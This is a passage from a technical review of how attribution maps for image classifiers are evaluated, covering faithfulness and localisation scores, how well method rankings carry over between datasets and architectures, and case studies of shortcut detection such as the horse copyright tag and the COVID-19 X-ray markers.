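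$$-\log \frac{\exp\bigl(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\bigr)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two maps and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the transformed map of an image resembles the map of the transformed image more than it resembles the maps of other images. The training doesn't use outlines of the tumours.

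Akter and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with and without this addition to distinguish three types of brain tumour. Their dataset has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and they repeated the experiment on five splits that kept each patient's slices together:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
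| Energy inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF is a removal test that works on superpixels instead of single pixels. Both localisation scores rose for the whole dataset and for each tumour type. Of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

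These results don't prove that faithfulness stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between the five splits, and the scores compare maps of two different networks. Both areas rose by 0.05, as would be expected if the second network simply kept more of its confidence when pixels were missing. The experiment also used only one dataset, architecture, attribution method and random seed. Still, it shows that a developer who reported only the pointing game would have claimed an improvement in the explanations that the other scores don't support. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting localisation and faithfulness separately, along with a direct measure of the property that training targets. In their own experiment, that property was consistency under flips and crops, which they did not measure.

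The results for pituitary tumours show that a localisation score can reveal little about why a map and a marked region differ. Both networks classified over 94 per cent of these tumours correctly, but the peak of the map was on the tumour in only 7 per cent of slices with ordinary training and 13 per cent with consistency training. Earlier research on the same dataset found that the type of tumour can be predicted from the rest of the image, partly because the choice of slice and the visible anatomy differ between types. If the networks rely on those cues, maps that miss the tumour correctly show what the networks use.

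## Whether results carry over to other classes, datasets and architectures

Most of the experiments described so far used one or two datasets and a handful of networks. How much of this evidence applies to a developer's own network and images depends on what differs. A map for one class may reveal little about how the network chose between classes, the map of an image may change when the network is retrained on slightly different data, and a ranking of attribution methods may not hold on a new dataset or architecture.

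### Why this class and not another?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two attribution maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. Rudin, who argues for building interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones, takes this as a sign that a map can show which part of an image matters without showing how the network uses it.

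Both maps could still be correct. Suppose a classifier simply adds up contributions from parts of the image:

| Part of the image | Husky | Shih-tzu | Flute | Husky minus shih-tzu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Eyes | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the software scales each map to its own maximum, the husky and flute maps look identical, although the husky score is ten times as high. The husky and shih-tzu maps both peak on the muzzle, a region that doesn't help separate the two breeds. A map of the difference between two class scores, called a contrastive map, marks only the eyes.

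The attribution method can also make maps for different classes look similar. Attention rollout ignores the class by design, and guided backpropagation almost ignores it. The grid tests and the cartoon birds can reveal this, and the breast-MRI study showed how much Grad-CAM's deletion score depends on class information.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the questions "why a husky?", "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and "why a dog?" need different maps. Fur texture might separate huskies from shih-tzus but be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog rather than a cat. Ordinary deletion and insertion curves follow the probability of one class, so they test only how well a map answers "why a husky?"

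They propose four scores for the other questions, all based on deletion. Let $A$ be the predicted class and $B$ the runner-up from the same group of classes. The groups come from WordNet, a database of word meanings, which puts sports cars, cabs and limousines under "car". Write $f_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$, and $x_\alpha$ for the image after a fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels, those the map ranks highest, have turned black. Each score is the area under a curve as $\alpha$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9:

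- Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS), for one class against another: the gap $f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)$ after removal of the pixels that favour $B$ over $A$.
- Class Group Contrastivity (CGC), for one class against the rest of its group: half the sum of the drop in $f_A$ and the average rise among the other classes.
- Pointwise Group Score (PGS), for a whole group: the average drop among its classes.
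- Contrastive Group Score (CGS), for one group against another: half the sum of the average drop in the first group and the average rise in the second.

Higher scores are better on all four metrics. Unlike the other three, CCS doesn't subtract the gap that existed before anything was removed, so a map can score well without identifying anything that separates the two classes. For example, if $A$ starts at 0.8 and $B$ at 0.1, a map that marks only irrelevant background keeps a gap of 0.7.

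Elisha and colleagues tested nine methods (ten by their count, which includes one twice) on two CNNs and two transformers, with images from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. They adapted some of the methods to each question, for example by using a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. These are the results on ImageNet for one network of each kind:

| Network | Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
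| ResNet-50 | Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-50 | SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B | Iterated Integrated Attributions | 20.1 | 4.5 | 39.2 | 29.7 |
| ViT-B | Transformer Attribution | 18.5 | 4.1 | 37.2 | 27.1 |
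| ViT-B | Generic Attention Explainability | 18.2 | 4.0 | 36.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B | Attention rollout | 14.7 | 3.2 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| ViT-B | Grad-CAM | 12.5 | 2.7 | 26.8 | 20.6 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients to the network's inner layers, ranked first in every comparison. Three of the four researchers who developed the new scores also helped invent this method.

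Elisha and colleagues infer from the higher PGS and CGS values that groups are easier to explain than single classes. But the columns aren't comparable. The probabilities of the classes in a group sum to at most 1, so the average drop in a group of three can't exceed a third. PGS values of 46 therefore can't be plain percentages unless nearly all the groups are tiny.

Comparing within columns is safer and suggests that the question made little difference. For the four networks on ImageNet and COCO, the four scores ranked the methods identically, except for one swap between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. Ordinary deletion gave a similar ranking. Attention rollout, whose standard form gives the same map for every question, even beat Grad-CAM on the transformers in both contrasts between classes. The new scores therefore seem to measure mostly what deletion already measured.

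Iterated Integrated Attributions ranked third on CDROP, an older contrastive score. Elisha and colleagues treat this as evidence against CDROP, since the method's maps look focused and do well on the team's own scores. But a disagreement between two scores doesn't show which one is wrong. The distinction between the three questions is still useful, and a developer who wants to know why a network confuses two breeds should ask for a contrastive map.

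### Retraining on slightly different images

A network that has learned to recognise pandas by the dark patches around their eyes should still do so if trained without one particular panda photograph. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into two scores, MeGe (mean generalisability) and ReCo (relative consistency).

They split the data at random into $k$ equal parts, or folds, and train $k$ networks, each on all the folds but one. Network $f_i$ never sees fold $i$ during training. For every image in fold $i$, they compute a map from $f_i$ and compare it with the maps from the other networks, all of which trained on that image. The distance between two maps is

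$$\delta = 1 - |\rho|,$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between their pixels. They never compare maps of different images, because two pandas rarely have their eyes in the same place.

The distances then go into two sets. $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ contains those for which both networks classified the image correctly, and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ those for which only one did. Fel and colleagues discard cases in which both were wrong. MeGe uses only the first set:

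$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean of } \mathcal{S}^{=}}$$

It is high if two networks that are both right produce similar maps. ReCo is based on the idea that networks that disagree should have different maps, so that some threshold $\gamma$ separates the small distances in $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ from the large ones in $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. For a given threshold, let $a$ be the share of the distances up to $\gamma$ that come from $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, and $b$ the share of the distances above $\gamma$ that come from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. Then

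$$\text{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\,(a + b - 1).$$

Suppose $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ contains 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean of $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ is 0.3, so MeGe is 1/1.3, or 0.77. The best threshold for ReCo is 0.6. Four of the five distances up to 0.6 belong to $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, and both distances above it belong to $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$, so ReCo is 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. (Fel and colleagues call this quantity balanced accuracy, which normally divides by the size of each set instead. That would give 0.75 here.)

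They used five folds and seven attribution methods. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, together with a faithfulness score, the correlation between the total attribution of random groups of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are set to zero. The last column is for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does:

| Method | Faithfulness, ResNet-18 | MeGe, ResNet-18 | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
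|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Some of the MeGe values are below 0.5, which the formula can't produce with distances between 0 and 1. They must come from a different distance or scale, so they are useful only for comparison with one another.

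Integrated Gradients and gradient times input have higher MeGe values than SmoothGrad but very low ReCo values. Fel and colleagues explain that both methods multiply by the image, which is the same for every network, so their maps look alike whatever the networks have learned. A method that always highlighted a blob in the centre of the image would get a perfect MeGe for the same reason, but its ReCo would be low because the distances between its maps would be zero whether or not the networks' predictions agreed.

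Results varied with the dataset. RISE had a MeGe of 0.66 and a ReCo of 0.59 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet with ResNet-50, but 0.52 and 0.37 on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-18. Fel and colleagues prefer RISE to Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but Grad-CAM did better on all three scores on CIFAR-10. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, Grad-CAM had a MeGe of 0.67 and a ReCo of 0.59.

The choice of network mattered even more. SmoothGrad had one of the lowest ReCo values on ResNet-18 and the highest on the 1-Lipschitz network, although the two kinds of network were about equally accurate. The 1-Lipschitz networks were also much smaller, with only three convolutional layers, so the Lipschitz constraint may not fully explain the difference.

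### Why a faithful map can score badly

Fel and colleagues also deliberately damaged their networks, by adding noise to some of the weights or training with up to 30 per cent wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, but the faithfulness score stayed about the same. This is reasonable, because a map can accurately describe a bad network. If a network has memorised an odd detail of each training image, a faithful map will mark that detail, and the map from a network that was not trained on the image will mark something else.

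If one good network recognises dogs by their ears and another by their muzzles, faithful maps of the two will differ and MeGe will be low. ReCo also assumes that networks which disagree use different pixels, but two networks might both rely on a dog's face and still disagree about whether it is a husky or a malamute.

MeGe and ReCo scores therefore depend on both the network and the attribution method. Fel and colleagues suggest first establishing that the method is faithful. If a method is known to be faithful, a low MeGe shows that what the network relies on depends heavily on which images it was trained on.

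### Do rankings hold on other datasets?

Someone choosing an attribution method needs to know whether the method that did best in a published comparison would also do best on their own images. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared 14 methods on eight datasets, from handwritten digits 28 pixels wide to ImageNet. They tested the methods on 256 correctly classified images from each dataset, using more than a dozen scores, most of them removal tests.

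On the datasets with the smallest images, most methods beat a random map on nearly every score. On the larger images, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which produce coarse maps, did well on some scores, while methods that produce finer maps, such as DeepLIFT, did well on others.

The effect of the dataset is clearest in a comparison of two closely related methods, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's maps over many reference images, so it takes much more computation. On ImageNet, it beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of images by most scores. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score, so a test on digits alone would have favoured the method that does worse on ImageNet.

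The network changed along with the size of the images, from a CNN with two convolutional layers to ResNet-20 and ResNet-18, so either could have caused the reversal. Some of the variation between datasets may also be noise. One of the scores removes 100 random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the attributions. A hundred sets are a tiny fraction of those possible in a large photograph, and repeated measurements of the same map varied a lot. They varied much less when Gevaert and colleagues removed whole segments instead.

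They advise developers to run their own comparison. In their ImageNet example, they first use a pilot with 64 images to discard scores that rank the methods inconsistently from image to image, or that duplicate one another. They then use the remaining scores to compare each method with a random map, and the best methods with each other. This still didn't produce a clear winner, since Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most scores but did much worse on two.

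### Do rankings hold on other CNNs?

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, varied the network and the dataset separately. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight attribution methods, six CNNs and four datasets: aerial photographs, dishes, scenes and ImageNet. They removed pixels in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, which gave 26 rankings in all. For three of the datasets and three of the CNNs, they calculated how well the rankings agreed:

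| What changed | Comparisons | Rank correlation above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The CNN | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| The order of removal | 9 | 0 |

Relevance propagation came last on ImageNet with Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. With VGG-19, guided backpropagation was among the best methods on ImageNet but third from last on photographs of dishes.

Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the aerial photographs in a single training run. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, especially after the first 100 passes. A developer who trains a network for longer probably doesn't need to repeat the comparison.

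The correlation threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods, some of which are closely related. Small differences in score can swap the ranks of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input without mattering to anyone who uses the maps. A ranking with a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 would still carry over to a useful extent.

The same caution applies to Duan and colleagues' findings on ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. They conclude that its rankings are no more consistent than those from simple removal, because none of its correlations exceeded 0.8. But Rong and colleagues, who developed ROAD, had reported a correlation of only 0.61 between the two orders of removal. Duan and colleagues also tested ROAD in only four cases (ResNet-18 on aerial photographs and Inception-v4 on dishes, each in both orders). Their test shows that ROAD doesn't make rankings universal,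 which Rong and colleagues had not tested.

Duan and colleagues combine all 26 cases into one ranking. They count how often each method beats each other method and convert the share of wins $P$ into log odds, $\log\bigl(P/(1-P)\bigr)$. A method that beats another method in 20 of 26 cases gets $\log(20/6)$, or about 1.2. They then find scores whose differences match these values. Gradient times input scored highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, scored lowest at −3.97.

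This leaderboard is a poor guide to any one network because the individual rankings differ so much. Duan and colleagues hope that the problem of unfamiliar images will cancel out over many cases, but averaging can't remove an error that favours the same methods every time. Fel and colleagues point out that a removal test may favour methods that use the same baseline as the test, and gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero. In the cartoon-bird test, where the networks had trained on birds with missing parts, the importance scores from gradient times input had almost no correlation with each part's real effect.

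### From CNNs to transformers

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on one CNN (ResNet-50) and seven transformer variants. On each network, they ranked the 11 methods that work on all eight. The rank correlation between networks averaged 0.35 across all pairs (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Identical rankings would give an average of 1, and shuffled rankings would give 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

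These rankings come from the pointing game with boxes. Many methods score close to the maximum on it, so their order is partly luck. The result also concerns localisation rather than faithfulness. The benchmark included a faithfulness correlation, but its values were all close to zero and couldn't separate the methods (p = 0.57).

The low average correlation of 0.35 is largely due to Grad-CAM and the related Grad-CAM++, which both did well on ResNet-50 but worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2. Recalculating from the published scores without these two methods raises the average to 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 from 0.17 to 0.87. Only seven of the 28 model pairs include the CNN, so the average doesn't measure the gap between CNNs and transformers.

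Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to the model's linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention and lets every position use information from the whole image. They say this makes the final feature maps flatter than those of other transformers, so Grad-CAM's peak often lands away from the object.

Grad-CAM++ fails on the standard ViT too, where it scored 0.49 while Grad-CAM scored 0.93. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, but Grad-CAM++ gives each position $(i,j)$ of feature map $k$ its own weight:

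$$\alpha_{ij}^{k} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 S_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 S_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \displaystyle\sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k \dfrac{\partial^3 S_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

When attention connects every patch to every other, the terms in the denominator of Grad-CAM++ can nearly cancel, and dividing by a number close to zero magnifies tiny fluctuations. This fits the stability measurements, in which Grad-CAM++ was far less stable than Grad-CAM on the standard ViT (17.2 compared with 1.9, where lower is better) but equally stable on Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows (both 0.2). The exact figures depend on the software, since a second implementation of Grad-CAM that took its feature maps from a slightly different point in the ViT scored 0.27.

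### Why another large benchmark found better agreement

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, they found that rankings of methods usually carry over between datasets and between architectures, with no general divide between CNNs and transformers. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 methods and 20 scores to images, 3D scans and 3D point clouds. The image tests use ImageNet, retinal scans and aerial photographs, with two CNNs (ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0) and one transformer (DeiT).

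They name two exceptions. Grad-CAM and its relatives varied more between architectures, perhaps because the last layers of different networks represent different things. Relevance propagation varied between CNNs and transformers, which need different propagation rules. The first exception matches how Nishankar and colleagues' correlations change when the two CAM methods are excluded, so the benchmarks disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

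The choice of networks explains part of the remaining difference. DeiT is a plain ViT with ordinary attention, and LATEC's image tests include no network like EfficientViT, on which Grad-CAM did worst. Nishankar and colleagues tested only one CNN, so their results can't show whether rankings differ more between a CNN and a transformer than between two CNNs. Duan and colleagues' results suggest that rankings can differ a lot between two CNNs.

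The scores differ too. LATEC measures faithfulness, robustness and complexity, but not localisation, because that would need marked regions. It also averages many scores, which reduces noise but can hide disagreement. Transformer Attribution, which combines attention with relevance propagation, came first of 17 methods on three of LATEC's faithfulness scores for images, including ROAD, and 16th or 17th on three others. For occlusion and three other methods, the faithfulness, robustness and complexity scores agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27 per cent of cases.

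The ranking of Expected Gradients depends heavily on which scores are used. The method averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training images, and Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice because it ranked near the top for both faithfulness and robustness. Its robustness ranking on images comes largely from three similar scores that all put it first, but it was seventh of 17 on max-sensitivity. Nishankar and colleagues, who call the method GradientSHAP, measured robustness only by max-sensitivity and found it tenth of 11 on ResNet-50.

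Together, the two benchmarks suggest that rankings of gradient and perturbation methods carry over between CNNs and plain transformers better than rankings that include Grad-CAM or relevance propagation. They also give reason to check whether Grad-CAM works on a new kind of attention before relying on it. It is still unclear how far faithfulness rankings transfer to the newer transformers, because LATEC didn't include these networks and the faithfulness correlation of Nishankar and colleagues couldn't distinguish between the methods.

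### Classes defined by a phrase

The classifiers discussed so far have a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a vision-language model, turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and scores their similarity, so a user can add a class by typing its name. An attribution map for CLIP shows which pixels raise the score for one phrase, such as "husky", but not why that phrase scored higher than another.

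Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, tested seven attribution methods on CLIP with almost 2,000 artworks, in which annotators had drawn boxes around motifs such as angels, beards and Saint Sebastian. CLIP had no extra training on these pictures. For each map, Schneider kept the pixels above a threshold, drew a box around the largest connected area, and counted a success if its IoU with the annotators' box was at least 0.5. Each method used whichever threshold suited it best. These are the success rates of six of the methods:

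| Method | IconArt | ArtDL |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 0.148 | 0.302 |
| LeGrad | 0.137 | 0.255 |
| gScoreCAM | 0.112 | 0.173 |
| Score-CAM | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.058 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.036 | 0.070 |

The methods ranked in the same order in both collections, although two pairs of adjacent methods swapped places at an IoU threshold of 0.3. CLIP Surgery was designed for CLIP and modifies its attention while computing the map. Grad-CAM came last, although it localised well on most of the networks in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark.

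Even the best method usually missed the motif, especially when it was small. With the easier threshold of 0.3, CLIP Surgery succeeded on 66 per cent of large motifs in IconArt and 9 per cent of small ones. The test can't distinguish a bad map from a model that can't recognise Saint Sebastian. The comparison between methods is also somewhat uneven, because LeGrad was applied to a transformer version of CLIP and the others to a CNN version.

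## Finding faults in real classifiers with attribution maps

Even without a reliable ranking of attribution methods, a developer may benefit from a map that exposes a fault in a particular classifier. Test accuracy often doesn't reveal such faults because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, the test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so a classifier that relies on them still scores well. Two of the best-known successes of attribution maps concern such shortcuts, one in a horse classifier and the other in classifiers for COVID-19, but controlled experiments have been less encouraging.

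### The horse classifier

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a CNN already trained on ImageNet. The other was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique for summarising small patches of an image statistically. They were about equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 81.6 per cent for the CNN and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

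The CNN's relevance propagation maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps often highlighted the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom, because they came from the same online source.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the CNN's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits show that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, whether or not relevance propagation is faithful in general.

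The tag is visible in the photographs and could have been found without a map, but researchers used the collection as a benchmark for years before noticing it. They discovered it by inspecting maps, an approach that *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had used to look for flaws in the same collection.

The tag was also common, which helped. Someone who looks at the maps of ten random horse pictures has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one picture with a tag. If only 1 per cent of the pictures had a tag, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

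### Clustering the maps of a whole dataset

To avoid relying on such luck, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups. It first shrinks every map to a small grid, such as 20 by 20, and links each map to the ones most similar to it. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that records how many links each map has. The method then calculates the eigenvalues of

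$$L = D - W.$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose there are six maps, three that highlight a horse and three that highlight a tag. If each map is linked only to the other two of its kind, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so some eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the number of eigenvalues before a sudden jump in the sorted list suggests how many groups there are. A person then looks at examples from each group. The experiments on photographs used a normalised version of $L$.

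For the Fisher vector classifier, the attribution maps for horse images formed four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other features of riding events. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs instead of the maps did not separate the tagged ones.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the CNN that people had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes. The CNN needed square images, so the software padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue bands at the top and bottom, and one small group of maps highlighted these bands. To confirm that the CNN used them, Lapuschkin and colleagues padded the images in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and sky blue lowered it much less. Plain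 bands also raised the aeroplane score of pictures of other objects.

The maps contributed more here than in the horse case, since the bands weren't in the original photographs, so nobody could have found them by browsing the collection. But the fault was less serious, because the CNN still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves.

One extra discovery shows that clustering can find a fault that manual inspection misses, but not how often. SpRAy also compares maps position by position, so it probably works best for cues that stay in one place. A tag whose position changed from picture to picture would produce maps with little in common.

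### The COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, many research teams reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained CNNs in the same way to find out what such classifiers learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

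The first sign of trouble came from new data rather than attribution maps, when the CNNs lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive case would close the gap, and neither did. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they set out to pinpoint the shortcuts only after seeing this drop.

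Their Expected Gradients maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows added by the papers' authors, the corners of the image and the shoulders. For further clues, the researchers trained a generative model to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The model changed the appearance of the lungs, which is medically reasonable, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the edges of the image.

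DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions by editing X-rays. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size:

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the negative image's marker on the positive image | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
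| Put the positive image's marker on the negative image | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Move the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

These figures, which come from individual examples, show that a medically irrelevant marker could change the prediction enormously, but they don't show the average effect.

The maps helped to explain why the classifiers were unreliable, though the unreliability could be discovered without them. DeGrave and colleagues also found some of the same possible shortcuts more simply, by averaging all the X-rays from each source. The averages showed differences in side markers and image borders. Averaging images can reveal which shortcuts are available, but not whether a particular network uses them.

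DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at new hospitals isn't enough, because some shortcuts work there too, and that explanations should be required before clinical use. Their evidence for the first point is convincing. They found that CNNs can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at both the original and the new hospitals, so a classifier could exploit a difference in infection rates between men and women wherever that difference held. But they showed this by training networks to predict sex, and a heatmap probably wouldn't have revealed it, since a highlighted chest could mean many things.

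### Four kinds of planted fault

Case reports describe faults that somebody found. To learn which faults maps can reveal, researchers have to plant them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in the training data, in the network's weights and in the images that it had to classify, and compared up to 15 or so attribution methods on each. Similarity is measured by SSIM, for which 1 means identical maps:

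| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Every bird is on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | Maps highlighted the background |
| 10 per cent of the training labels are wrong | Maps of mislabelled images closely resembled those from a network trained on the right labels (0.73 to 0.99) |
| The top layers' weights are reset to random values | Maps from guided backpropagation and some related methods didn't change |
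| The network classifies pictures unlike its training data | Gradient maps of clothing looked fairly similar whether or not the network had trained on clothing (0.57 to 0.70) |

In the last test, the gradient maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, with rank correlations close to zero. A computer could therefore tell the maps apart, but a person comparing heatmaps might not.

The success with backgrounds is also less certain than it seems. The highest similarity scores, from 0.78 to 0.98, come from comparing each map with the same method's map of the empty background, so they partly measure the method's consistency. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with a plain mask of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08.

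Influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects a prediction, looked more promising than attribution maps for finding mislabelled images. In a small trial with 50 mislabelled images, a person using a ranking based on this idea found them after checking an average of 11 per cent of the training set.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the classifier was for sale. They firmly rejected classifiers that had been trained on random labels, had their top layer reset or were tested on unfamiliar breeds. They usually said this was because the predicted breeds were wrong, not because the maps looked odd.

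The classifier that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the maps, because it could label the pictures correctly. With gradient maps, its average rating was 2.35, compared with 3.88 for the sound classifier, and with SmoothGrad the ratings were 1.98 and 3.77. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the sound one, at 3.05 compared with 2.81. Two of the three methods therefore seem to have helped, though the artificial backgrounds may also have made participants suspicious. The study had no group that saw predictions without maps.

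### Known and unknown shortcuts

In these tests, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the person using the maps doesn't. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In each task they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

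They first checked that each network relied on its cue. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted class, $j$ the class that had the cue in training, and $x^{+}$ the image after the cue has been added. Their score is the probability that the cue changes the prediction to $j$:

$$P\bigl[f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

They counted a network as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. This test is similar to adding the tag to the sports car and doesn't use an attribution map.

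They then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the cue. These are the average similarities for bone age, again measured by SSIM:

| Method | Tag, faulty network | Tag, normal network | Blur, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

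All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network didn't. For dog breeds, gradient maps even matched the ideal slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). A developer therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the network relies on it.

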